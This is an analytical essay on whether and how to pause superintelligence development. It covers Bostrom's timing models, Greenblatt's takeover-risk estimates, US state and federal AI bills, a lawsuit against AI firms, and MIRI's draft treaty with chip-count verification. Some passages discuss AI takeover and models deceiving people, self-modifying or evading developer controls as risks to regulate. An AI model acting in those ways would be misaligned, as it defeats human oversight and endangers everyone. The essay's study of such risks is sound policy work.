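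The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped make the danger widely known, has since presented a case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die of something, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

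In one of Bostrom's models, people could expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. His other models allow for progress in safety research and for the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. In these models, a high risk is still often worth accepting, and in many of them the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and pause only briefly before using it fully.

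The 97% figure is based on a comparison between building superintelligence and never building it, but a pause only delays it. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of humanity. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a one-year pause saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of them, the threshold falls to 0.07 points. People who expect AI to cure almost everything should therefore require a larger reduction in risk to justify a pause than people who expect ordinary medical progress. But the second group usually worries less about extinction too, so someone's view of AI's abilities doesn't by itself determine whether they should favour a pause.

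Critics object mainly to what Bostrom leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances. He is 58, so he might benefit from faster medical progress, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter predicts that people will quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though it sets aside almost all moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that concern for existing people may be part of a more plausible moral view, and that its implications are worth working out. He has also stressed that choosing the best timeline would require other considerations.

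Future generations are the most important omission. A delay of a few years would make little difference to people born centuries from now, but extinction would prevent them from existing. Anyone who gives them much weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk.

The surgery comparison also leaves out the conflict between patients. A surgeon asks the patient for consent, but a few companies would be taking this risk for everyone, and not everyone would make the same choice. Someone with terminal cancer may have nothing to gain from waiting, while a healthy child could wait 20 years and still receive most of the benefit.

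### What a large effort might achieve

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much a serious effort would lower the risk of an AI takeover. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support, and under Plan E hardly anyone tries. Greenblatt's Plan C is narrower than Scott Alexander's, which covers every future without a pause.

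Greenblatt first put the risk of AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He thought Plan D was close to the situation at the time. He has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, because 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. By his newer estimates, enough political will to move from Plan D to Plan A would remove about 58% of the risk, down from about 84% by his first ones.

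The newer estimate accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt's co-author Eli Lifland is more pessimistic. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that he puts the risk of AI takeover at 28% under Plan A and 75% under Plan D. Another co-author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects about a 15% chance of catastrophe even under Plan A, according to a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

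All of these numbers are judgements, because no country has tried Plan A and researchers cannot run repeated trials of Plan D to count how often AI takes over. The forecasters know one another's arguments well but still disagree by 30 points about Plan D. Part of the gap may come from different assumptions about what the plan includes. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

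If Greenblatt's newer numbers are roughly right, a ten-year delay would lower the risk by 26 percentage points, or 2.6 points a year. This is well above the 0.7 points a year needed to outweigh the deaths superintelligence might have prevented, assuming a takeover would kill everyone. But someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% cannot justify a delay this way if superintelligence would end almost all deaths, because there is too little risk to remove.

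Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people who disagree should oppose anything like Plan A because of its costs. The scenario itself puts its chances of happening at between 3% and 15%. Greenblatt's 2025 article recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, which need less political will.

### The war economy of the 1940s

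The Second World War is the usual example of a society accepting large-scale sacrifice. American military spending rose from about 2% of output in 1940 to about 40% at its peak. The Manhattan Project was a small part of this, at 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. In February 1942 carmakers stopped producing civilian cars, and their factories made tanks, trucks and aircraft engines instead.

People had good wages and little to buy, so the government had to keep them from bidding up prices. It took some of their money in tax, and the number of people paying income tax grew from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million by the end of the war. It borrowed more by selling war bonds, which over 80 million Americans bought. It also controlled the prices of most goods and rationed sugar, meat, petrol and tyres so that shops did not run out. There was a black market, but consumer prices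 rose only a few per cent between the spring of 1943 and the end of the war. Prices rose about 18% in a year after most controls ended in 1946.

Many Americans became better off during the Second World War, as unemployment fell from over 14% in 1940 to about 1% in 1944 and pay differences narrowed. A hundred companies received about two-thirds of the value of military contracts. Other people suffered the worst losses. More than 400,000 Americans in uniform died, and the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps.

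The US war effort in the Second World War did not produce fairness by itself. President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in defence factories in 1941 only after the trade unionist A. Philip Randolph threatened to march on Washington. The Breakthrough Institute's *Bold and Fair Climate Mobilization Looks Different from WWII* argues that wartime gains for workers, women and Black Americans generally came from campaigns that faced stiff resistance, including from the government. It adds that weaker countries could bear unfair burdens, and notes that the Allies supported French colonial rule in North Africa after their victory there.

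### From climate policy to AI

Climate campaigners have long cited the war economy as proof that countries can change quickly. Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf examined this argument in *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?* (2013) and found useful lessons in how wartime governments raised money and moved workers into new jobs. They also found that the wartime model had severe limitations, because those governments often bypassed democratic procedures.

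They also thought that public support was almost guaranteed in a defensive war but unlikely for climate action in countries with powerful fossil-fuel interests, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Laurence Delina*. Those interests would press governments to spend on adaptation, such as sea walls, instead of cutting emissions. AI companies could similarly favour spending on society's resilience over limits on themselves.

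The comparison with mobilisation for the Second World War fits AI even less well than it fits climate policy, because the main sacrifice would be restraint. Climate policy, like the war, requires factories to build new things, such as wind turbines and power lines, while a pause in AI development would require companies not to train certain models. The United States also started its war effort with millions of unemployed people and idle factories, so it could produce far more weapons without cutting most people's consumption. A pause would not put unemployed people back to work or give contractors new orders to replace those they lost.

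In other ways, restraint would be easier than fighting a war. A government would not have to ration food or recruit an army to stop a training run, and people could go on using existing models, so the burden on most households would be comparatively small. But this also means that the losses would fall mainly on a few rich companies with strong reasons to resist. The benefit would be a catastrophe that did not happen, so the public would find it harder to judge whether the policy was working than Americans did in 1942, when they could follow the war's progress in the newspapers.

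The halt in car production is the closest wartime parallel to a pause. Carmakers accepted it partly because the Army bought what they made instead. Governments could similarly soften a pause by paying companies to use their chips for safety research or for medical work with existing models. Companies would keep some income and patients would keep some benefits, but the payments would not replace the profits investors expect from much more capable AI.

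### Who would pay for a pause?

Investors would probably lose first and most if AI development slowed. Share prices already reflect expected profits from models that do not exist yet, and Anthropic alone was worth around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026. Many of the losers would be ordinary savers whose pension funds own technology shares. Employees who hold shares and people who build data centres would lose too. Workers whose jobs AI threatens might gain, since they would have longer to retrain.

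Patients would bear a less visible loss, because nobody can identify the people whom a delayed drug would have saved. Exempting medical AI would reduce that loss. But an exemption would also create a loophole if medical AI were trained with the same methods as the restricted systems, so Yudkowsky would not insist on one.

A pause in AI development could delay cheap AI medical advice and teaching in parts of poorer countries that have few doctors and teachers. These countries have the least influence over whether a pause happens, although a catastrophe would harm them too. They would also find it hardest to cope with the effects of an unnecessary pause or of a failure to pause when one was needed.

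*AI 2040* includes the most generous plan for sharing the proceeds of a slowdown. Governments would charge fees for permits to use computing power and robots, and pay most of the money to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Hamamoto reports that the dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035. People in other countries would receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. *AI 2040* describes this gap as a concession to political reality rather than as fair.

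The dividend depends on extraordinary growth. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, even with AI progress held back. If growth stayed near its usual 3%, the fees would bring in far less, and investors would still have lost the profits they had hoped for. The dividend would also arrive years after the pause began, too late to do much for those who lost money at the start.

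Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would make the companies that create the risk help pay to reduce it and would slow them down a little, but it would not compensate anyone else.

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people want a pause in AI development, not what they would give up for one. Research on climate change suggests that many people might accept some sacrifice. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69% said they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would do the same. But respondents did not have to pay anything, and worry about the climate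 is older and better established than worry about AI. A comparable survey on AI would need to name the sacrifice, such as a smaller pension or a five-year wait for a cancer drug, and ask people of different ages and incomes separately.

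## National laws and new public bodies

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a major law usually depends on a problem, a proposal and a political opening coming together at one moment, so a country can worry about a danger for years without passing a law against it. He drew on 247 interviews with people who made or influenced American health and transport policy. In his account, officials first have to see a condition as a problem they ought to solve, often because a sudden, visible "focusing event" has drawn attention to it. Specialists need to have a workable proposal ready, because there is seldom time to invent one. The political mood must also allow action, for example after an election has brought in new leaders.

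Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It can close within months, so the outcome depends largely on people who already have a proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to. His account is easier to apply to past laws than to future ones, since it doesn't specify how bad an event has to be before officials act.

### California's veto and what followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The attorney general could have sued them over mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that smaller, specialised models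 might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the law requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days, share internal risk assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

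Kingdon's account explains part of this. In 2024 Wiener had a proposal and a majority, but no AI disaster had made the problem vivid. That was still true in September 2025, so something else must have changed. Academics whom Newsom had asked for advice recommended transparency, Wiener wrote a milder bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. A less flattering explanation, which fits equally well, is that such a law passes once it burdens the companies little enough.

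Amodei defends the milder approach in his June 2026 essay. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a strict law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules. The Hugging Face break-in followed a month later. In September Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to The Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The agency counts him among the possible presidential candidates who had rushed to publish plans for AI, which suggests that the politics had changed too.

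### What governments can already compel

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Amodei classes all three as transparency laws. They can force a company to reveal a danger, but the company still decides what to do next.

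The European Commission has stronger powers. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers apply to models on the European market, so they probably would not cover a company that used a dangerous model only inside its laboratory in California.

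The US government has no comparable power designed for AI safety, but it has used export controls to stop models. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that these controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June 2026, and that the government lifted them on 30 June. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a model is safe.

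Most other federal measures are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 created a process through which developers can share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as a contract. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers, but it could punish the company only afterwards. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην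 εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill would replace voluntary promises with criminal law. It would ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI, which according to The Standard means AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of word pieces in its training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion word pieces takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the pause would cover models far weaker than today's best. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

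The Standard reports that during the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. People could keep using existing chatbots. But unless the bill makes exceptions, a company that found a safety flaw in a released model could not retrain the model to fix it.

The AI pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. This condition depends on the government's readiness rather than the safety of AI, and politicians could manipulate it to lengthen or shorten the pause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the agency took a year to open, and it had no director until January 2012 because hostile senators blocked the nominee. Senators who wanted to prolong an AI pause could do the same. A president who wanted to end it could quickly fill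 the department with friends of the industry and issue weak rules.

After the pause, developers would have to submit a plan before building an advanced model and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

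### Can a regulator recognise superintelligence?

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published on 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier companies might already have broken such a law, because their models do as well as most people at translation, programming and many exams. The sponsors' statement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, though both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

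The newer wording is narrower, but a regulator would still have to decide which domains to count and whether a model must beat an average adult or the best specialist. Suppose a model beats people only at programming, mathematics and law. If the list also contains teaching and negotiation, the model exceeds people in three of five domains, which is most of them. If running a business and caring for patients are added, the model exceeds people in three of seven and no longer meets the definition.

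A bigger difficulty is that regulators can test a system's abilities only after someone has built it, and the ban is meant to stop anyone from building it. The bill therefore also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Regulators could test for all of these in weaker systems. But the tests would need thresholds too, because even a poker program deceives people when it bluffs.

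Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 uses an easier criterion to measure, namely whether AI can operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill would require federal testing of advanced AI and fine anyone who deployed it without complying at least $1 million a day.

Vague wording is especially risky in criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal provision if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, as the Supreme Court did with part of a sentencing law in 2015. Congress could reduce this risk by defining superintelligence in general terms and having the department publish the tests and scores that count, much as drug law lets officials add new substances to a list of controlled drugs. The limits would have to be well below superintelligence, because the tests are imprecise and a single mistake might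 be irreversible. A regulator could therefore enforce a ban on superintelligence, but the ban would also have to cover some less capable systems.

### Amodei's speed limit and Anthropic's narrower draft

Amodei's five principles of 30 November would slow progress towards such systems without banning them. As Common Dreams and InfoCom describe them, companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine it, and the government could block it if they found it unsafe. Independent evaluators would work inside each company. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Under the fifth principle, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. States could set stricter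 rules, and companies that followed the federal ones would still be liable for harm they caused.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If every new model has to wait 90 days before helping with the next, AI can improve itself in this way at most four times a year, however fast it works, or six times with a 60-day wait. This would barely restrict a company whose model generations are already several months apart, but it would matter a great deal if AI cut that interval to a week. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too small to count. To prevent this, the regulator would have to measure the total gain since the last wait.

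The bill Anthropic was showing lawmakers in October is much weaker. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out AI-powered fraud. A more serious omission for catastrophic risk is automated AI research, which Amodei listed in June as one of four areas needing mandatory tests.

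According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department examine companies and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finding it. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The draft would prohibit every other federal agency from suspending a model. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are central to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

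The numbers in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's SB 53, but they determine when the government may act rather than which risks companies must assess and plan for. The word "imminent" restricts the government even more than the numbers do. A model that might build an uncontrollable successor within a year is dangerous, but a judge could reasonably find that the risk is not imminent.

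In October, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done. He later cited it as evidence against Anthropic's sincerity. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

### One model under six sets of rules

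In a hypothetical case, a company with billions in revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Tests show that the model is far better than its predecessor at AI research and could help a skilled hacker, though there is no evidence of a planned attack. The company wants to use it to build a successor and then sell it in the United States and Europe.

| Rules | Before training | Before the model helps build a successor | Before release |
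|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill, during the pause | Training is illegal | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Sanders and Casar bill, after the pause | Submit a plan and get authorisation | Illegal if AI replaces human researchers | Get the department's approval |
| Amodei's principles | Assess the risks; the government can block training | Wait at least 60 to 90 days | Undergo independent tests; the government can block release |
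| Anthropic's October draft | Publish a safety framework | No wait; a judge can suspend the model if the risk is imminent | Publish a report; a judge can suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Send the state a confidential risk summary | Publish a report |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission | Probably nothing | Assess and reduce the risks; the Commission can restrict sales in Europe |

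Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove an imminent danger before stopping this model, which it probably could not do. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead require the company to convince the department that the model was safe enough. Nobody can yet measure such dangers reliably, so whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose. Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more than any of the numerical thresholds.

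### A lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to impose a freeze on more capable AI without waiting for Congress. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXSI (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill in September because he wanted "a more measured approach", but the lawsuit is hardly milder than the bill. The plaintiffs want an immediate order against developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The order would also stop work on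 AI that improves itself without human oversight (Legal Reader, *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*).

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business conduct, including violations of other laws. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously.

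Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If such statements help the plaintiffs win, companies will have a reason to say less about the dangers they see.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, though California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to the unlawful practice as a loss. The judge may also think the question belongs to elected politicians, as OpenAI argued in an earlier lawsuit in Hawaii, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Even if the plaintiffs win, the order would give each defendant a different limit and leave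 other developers free to catch up. The court would also have to decide what "more capable" means, with no department to help it.

State governments are bringing similar cases. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion is still pending. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

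### Capture, unchecked power and competition with China

A company that pays for its own inspection has some influence over the inspector. Anthropic's draft lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei takes as his model, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of these aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. A law could reduce companies' influence by having the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. The risk of regulatory capture is a weak argument for having no law, since companies would then write all their own rules.

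Brivael Le Pogam fears that large companies would write the rules, and he also fears the officials who would enforce them. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the people who would control its off switch. In his June essay, however, Amodei did ask for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has good reason to want them, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. Its draft therefore has a judge decide whether to stop a model, which protects companies but could be too slow if the model is already causing harm. A compromise would let the regulator stop a model for two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

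The most common objection is that the United States would fall behind. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of the lead Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones. The American companies would lose less than that, because they could sell the new model and continue their research in the meantime. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres. The Sanders and Casar pause is harder to defend against this objection, because setting up a department could easily take longer than the whole lead. Its sponsors rely on international agreements and export controls to prevent China from overtaking, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

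### The Congress of 2027

When the new Congress meets in January, Kingdon's conditions will be closer to being met than at any time since 2023. The break-ins of 2026 have made the problem visible, and Democrats, who tend to favour stricter rules, will control both chambers after the midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to prioritise the ban and the pause from its first day. But the ban has little chance of becoming law before 2029, even after Sanders's emergency speech, because it would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it. Support for a new department may also be hard to win. A House bill of June 2026 to create one had no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

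Milder proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, have supporters in both parties. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, The News reports. The Stop Rogue AI Act would only direct a federal agency to publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

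The most likely compromise is probably a federal law that requires tests and gives the government some power to block a model, in return for overriding state laws. Technology companies want a single set of rules, and many Republicans agree, which might persuade Trump to sign. Democrats have mostly resisted any weakening of state laws. They would have to decide whether a federal power to block a model, perhaps as narrow as the one in Anthropic's draft, was worth losing the disclosure and audit rules that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

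## International agreements and institutions

Even the strictest American law would leave the rest of the world free to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would stop development worldwide.

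### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would join first, because most frontier companies are there and the two countries together could persuade or press nearly all others to follow. They would form an Executive Council to run the agreement, and could later admit other powerful states or states with particular influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to have a say in changes, so that the rules can adapt quickly. Countries that joined would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused might face sanctions.

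Article I of MIRI's proposed treaty would bar members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, members would also have to prevent work that brings it materially closer. They would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent it anywhere in the world. By contrast, the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only forbids nuclear states to help others obtain nuclear weapons.

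The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and about a quarter of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

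To enforce these limits, members would move AI chips into facilities where inspectors could monitor them. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to train a model, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about half its theoretical maximum.

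| Chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could exceed the lower limit within about a week, but would need two years of continuous training to reach the upper one.

Limits on chips would lose their effect if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft treaty therefore also prohibits research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the inspections, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Developers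 of self-driving cars and other specialised systems could continue their work. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a new training method can begin as a page of notes. But perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Yudkowsky was more explicit in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A state could therefore be attacked for doing something banned by a treaty it had not signed. Scher and colleagues think the danger justifies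 firm measures, and compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers, but think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

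The draft treaty restricts training but largely leaves people free to use existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use it, which would require more intrusive inspections. In November 2025 they believed their treaty would work if governments adopted it at once. If METR is right that AI has since sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, controls on training alone may no longer be enough.

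### Counting chips

A trained model fits on a few disks, so inspectors could hardly find one by searching. Chips are easier to monitor because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Large clusters are also hard to hide, since 100,000 chips use well over 100 megawatts of electricity.

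Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Suppose there are ten million chips like the H100 and inspectors locate 99% of them. The missing 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days if someone assembled them in one place. Scher and colleagues therefore reject plans that monitor only new chips or rely on owners to come forward. They propose that police and intelligence agencies search for chips using sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections.

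After finding the chips, inspectors would need to determine whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. At first this would require continuous physical access to data centres. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this monitoring, but they are early in development.

Smuggling would make the chip count less reliable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Washington has tightened its export controls in response, and Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The export controls may slow China down now but make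 a later treaty harder to verify, because they encourage a supply chain that foreigners can't easily monitor. China would also have to declare any smuggled chips, so negotiators might have to offer an amnesty.

Better AI methods could weaken verification even if inspectors found every chip. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Companies have also learned to improve a trained model's answers by running it for longer. A treaty based on the size of training runs would miss much of this second kind of progress.

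### A coalition to remove the threat

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might accept such a treaty. It distinguishes an alliance such as NATO, which tries to deter an enemy by threatening to respond to an attack, from a defensive coalition, which works to defeat a threat. MIRI thinks deterrence would fail against superintelligence because some companies and states expect to win unlimited wealth and power, whatever the risks. Countries that want to survive would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

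MIRI's examples of rivals cooperating against a common enemy include Athens and Sparta, which fought Persia together, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Cooperation would not require everyone to be equally convinced of the danger. MIRI considers it plausible that either the United States or China would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other would have enough doubt to hesitate.

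*The Coalition* says little about what each member would contribute, though the draft treaty gives some idea. The United States and China would stop their own frontier companies and do much of the intelligence work. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could help control the supply of chips, memory and manufacturing equipment. Countries with few chips would mainly report them and refuse to host projects that others had banned. Because the burdens are uneven, some members would be tempted to leave the work to others.

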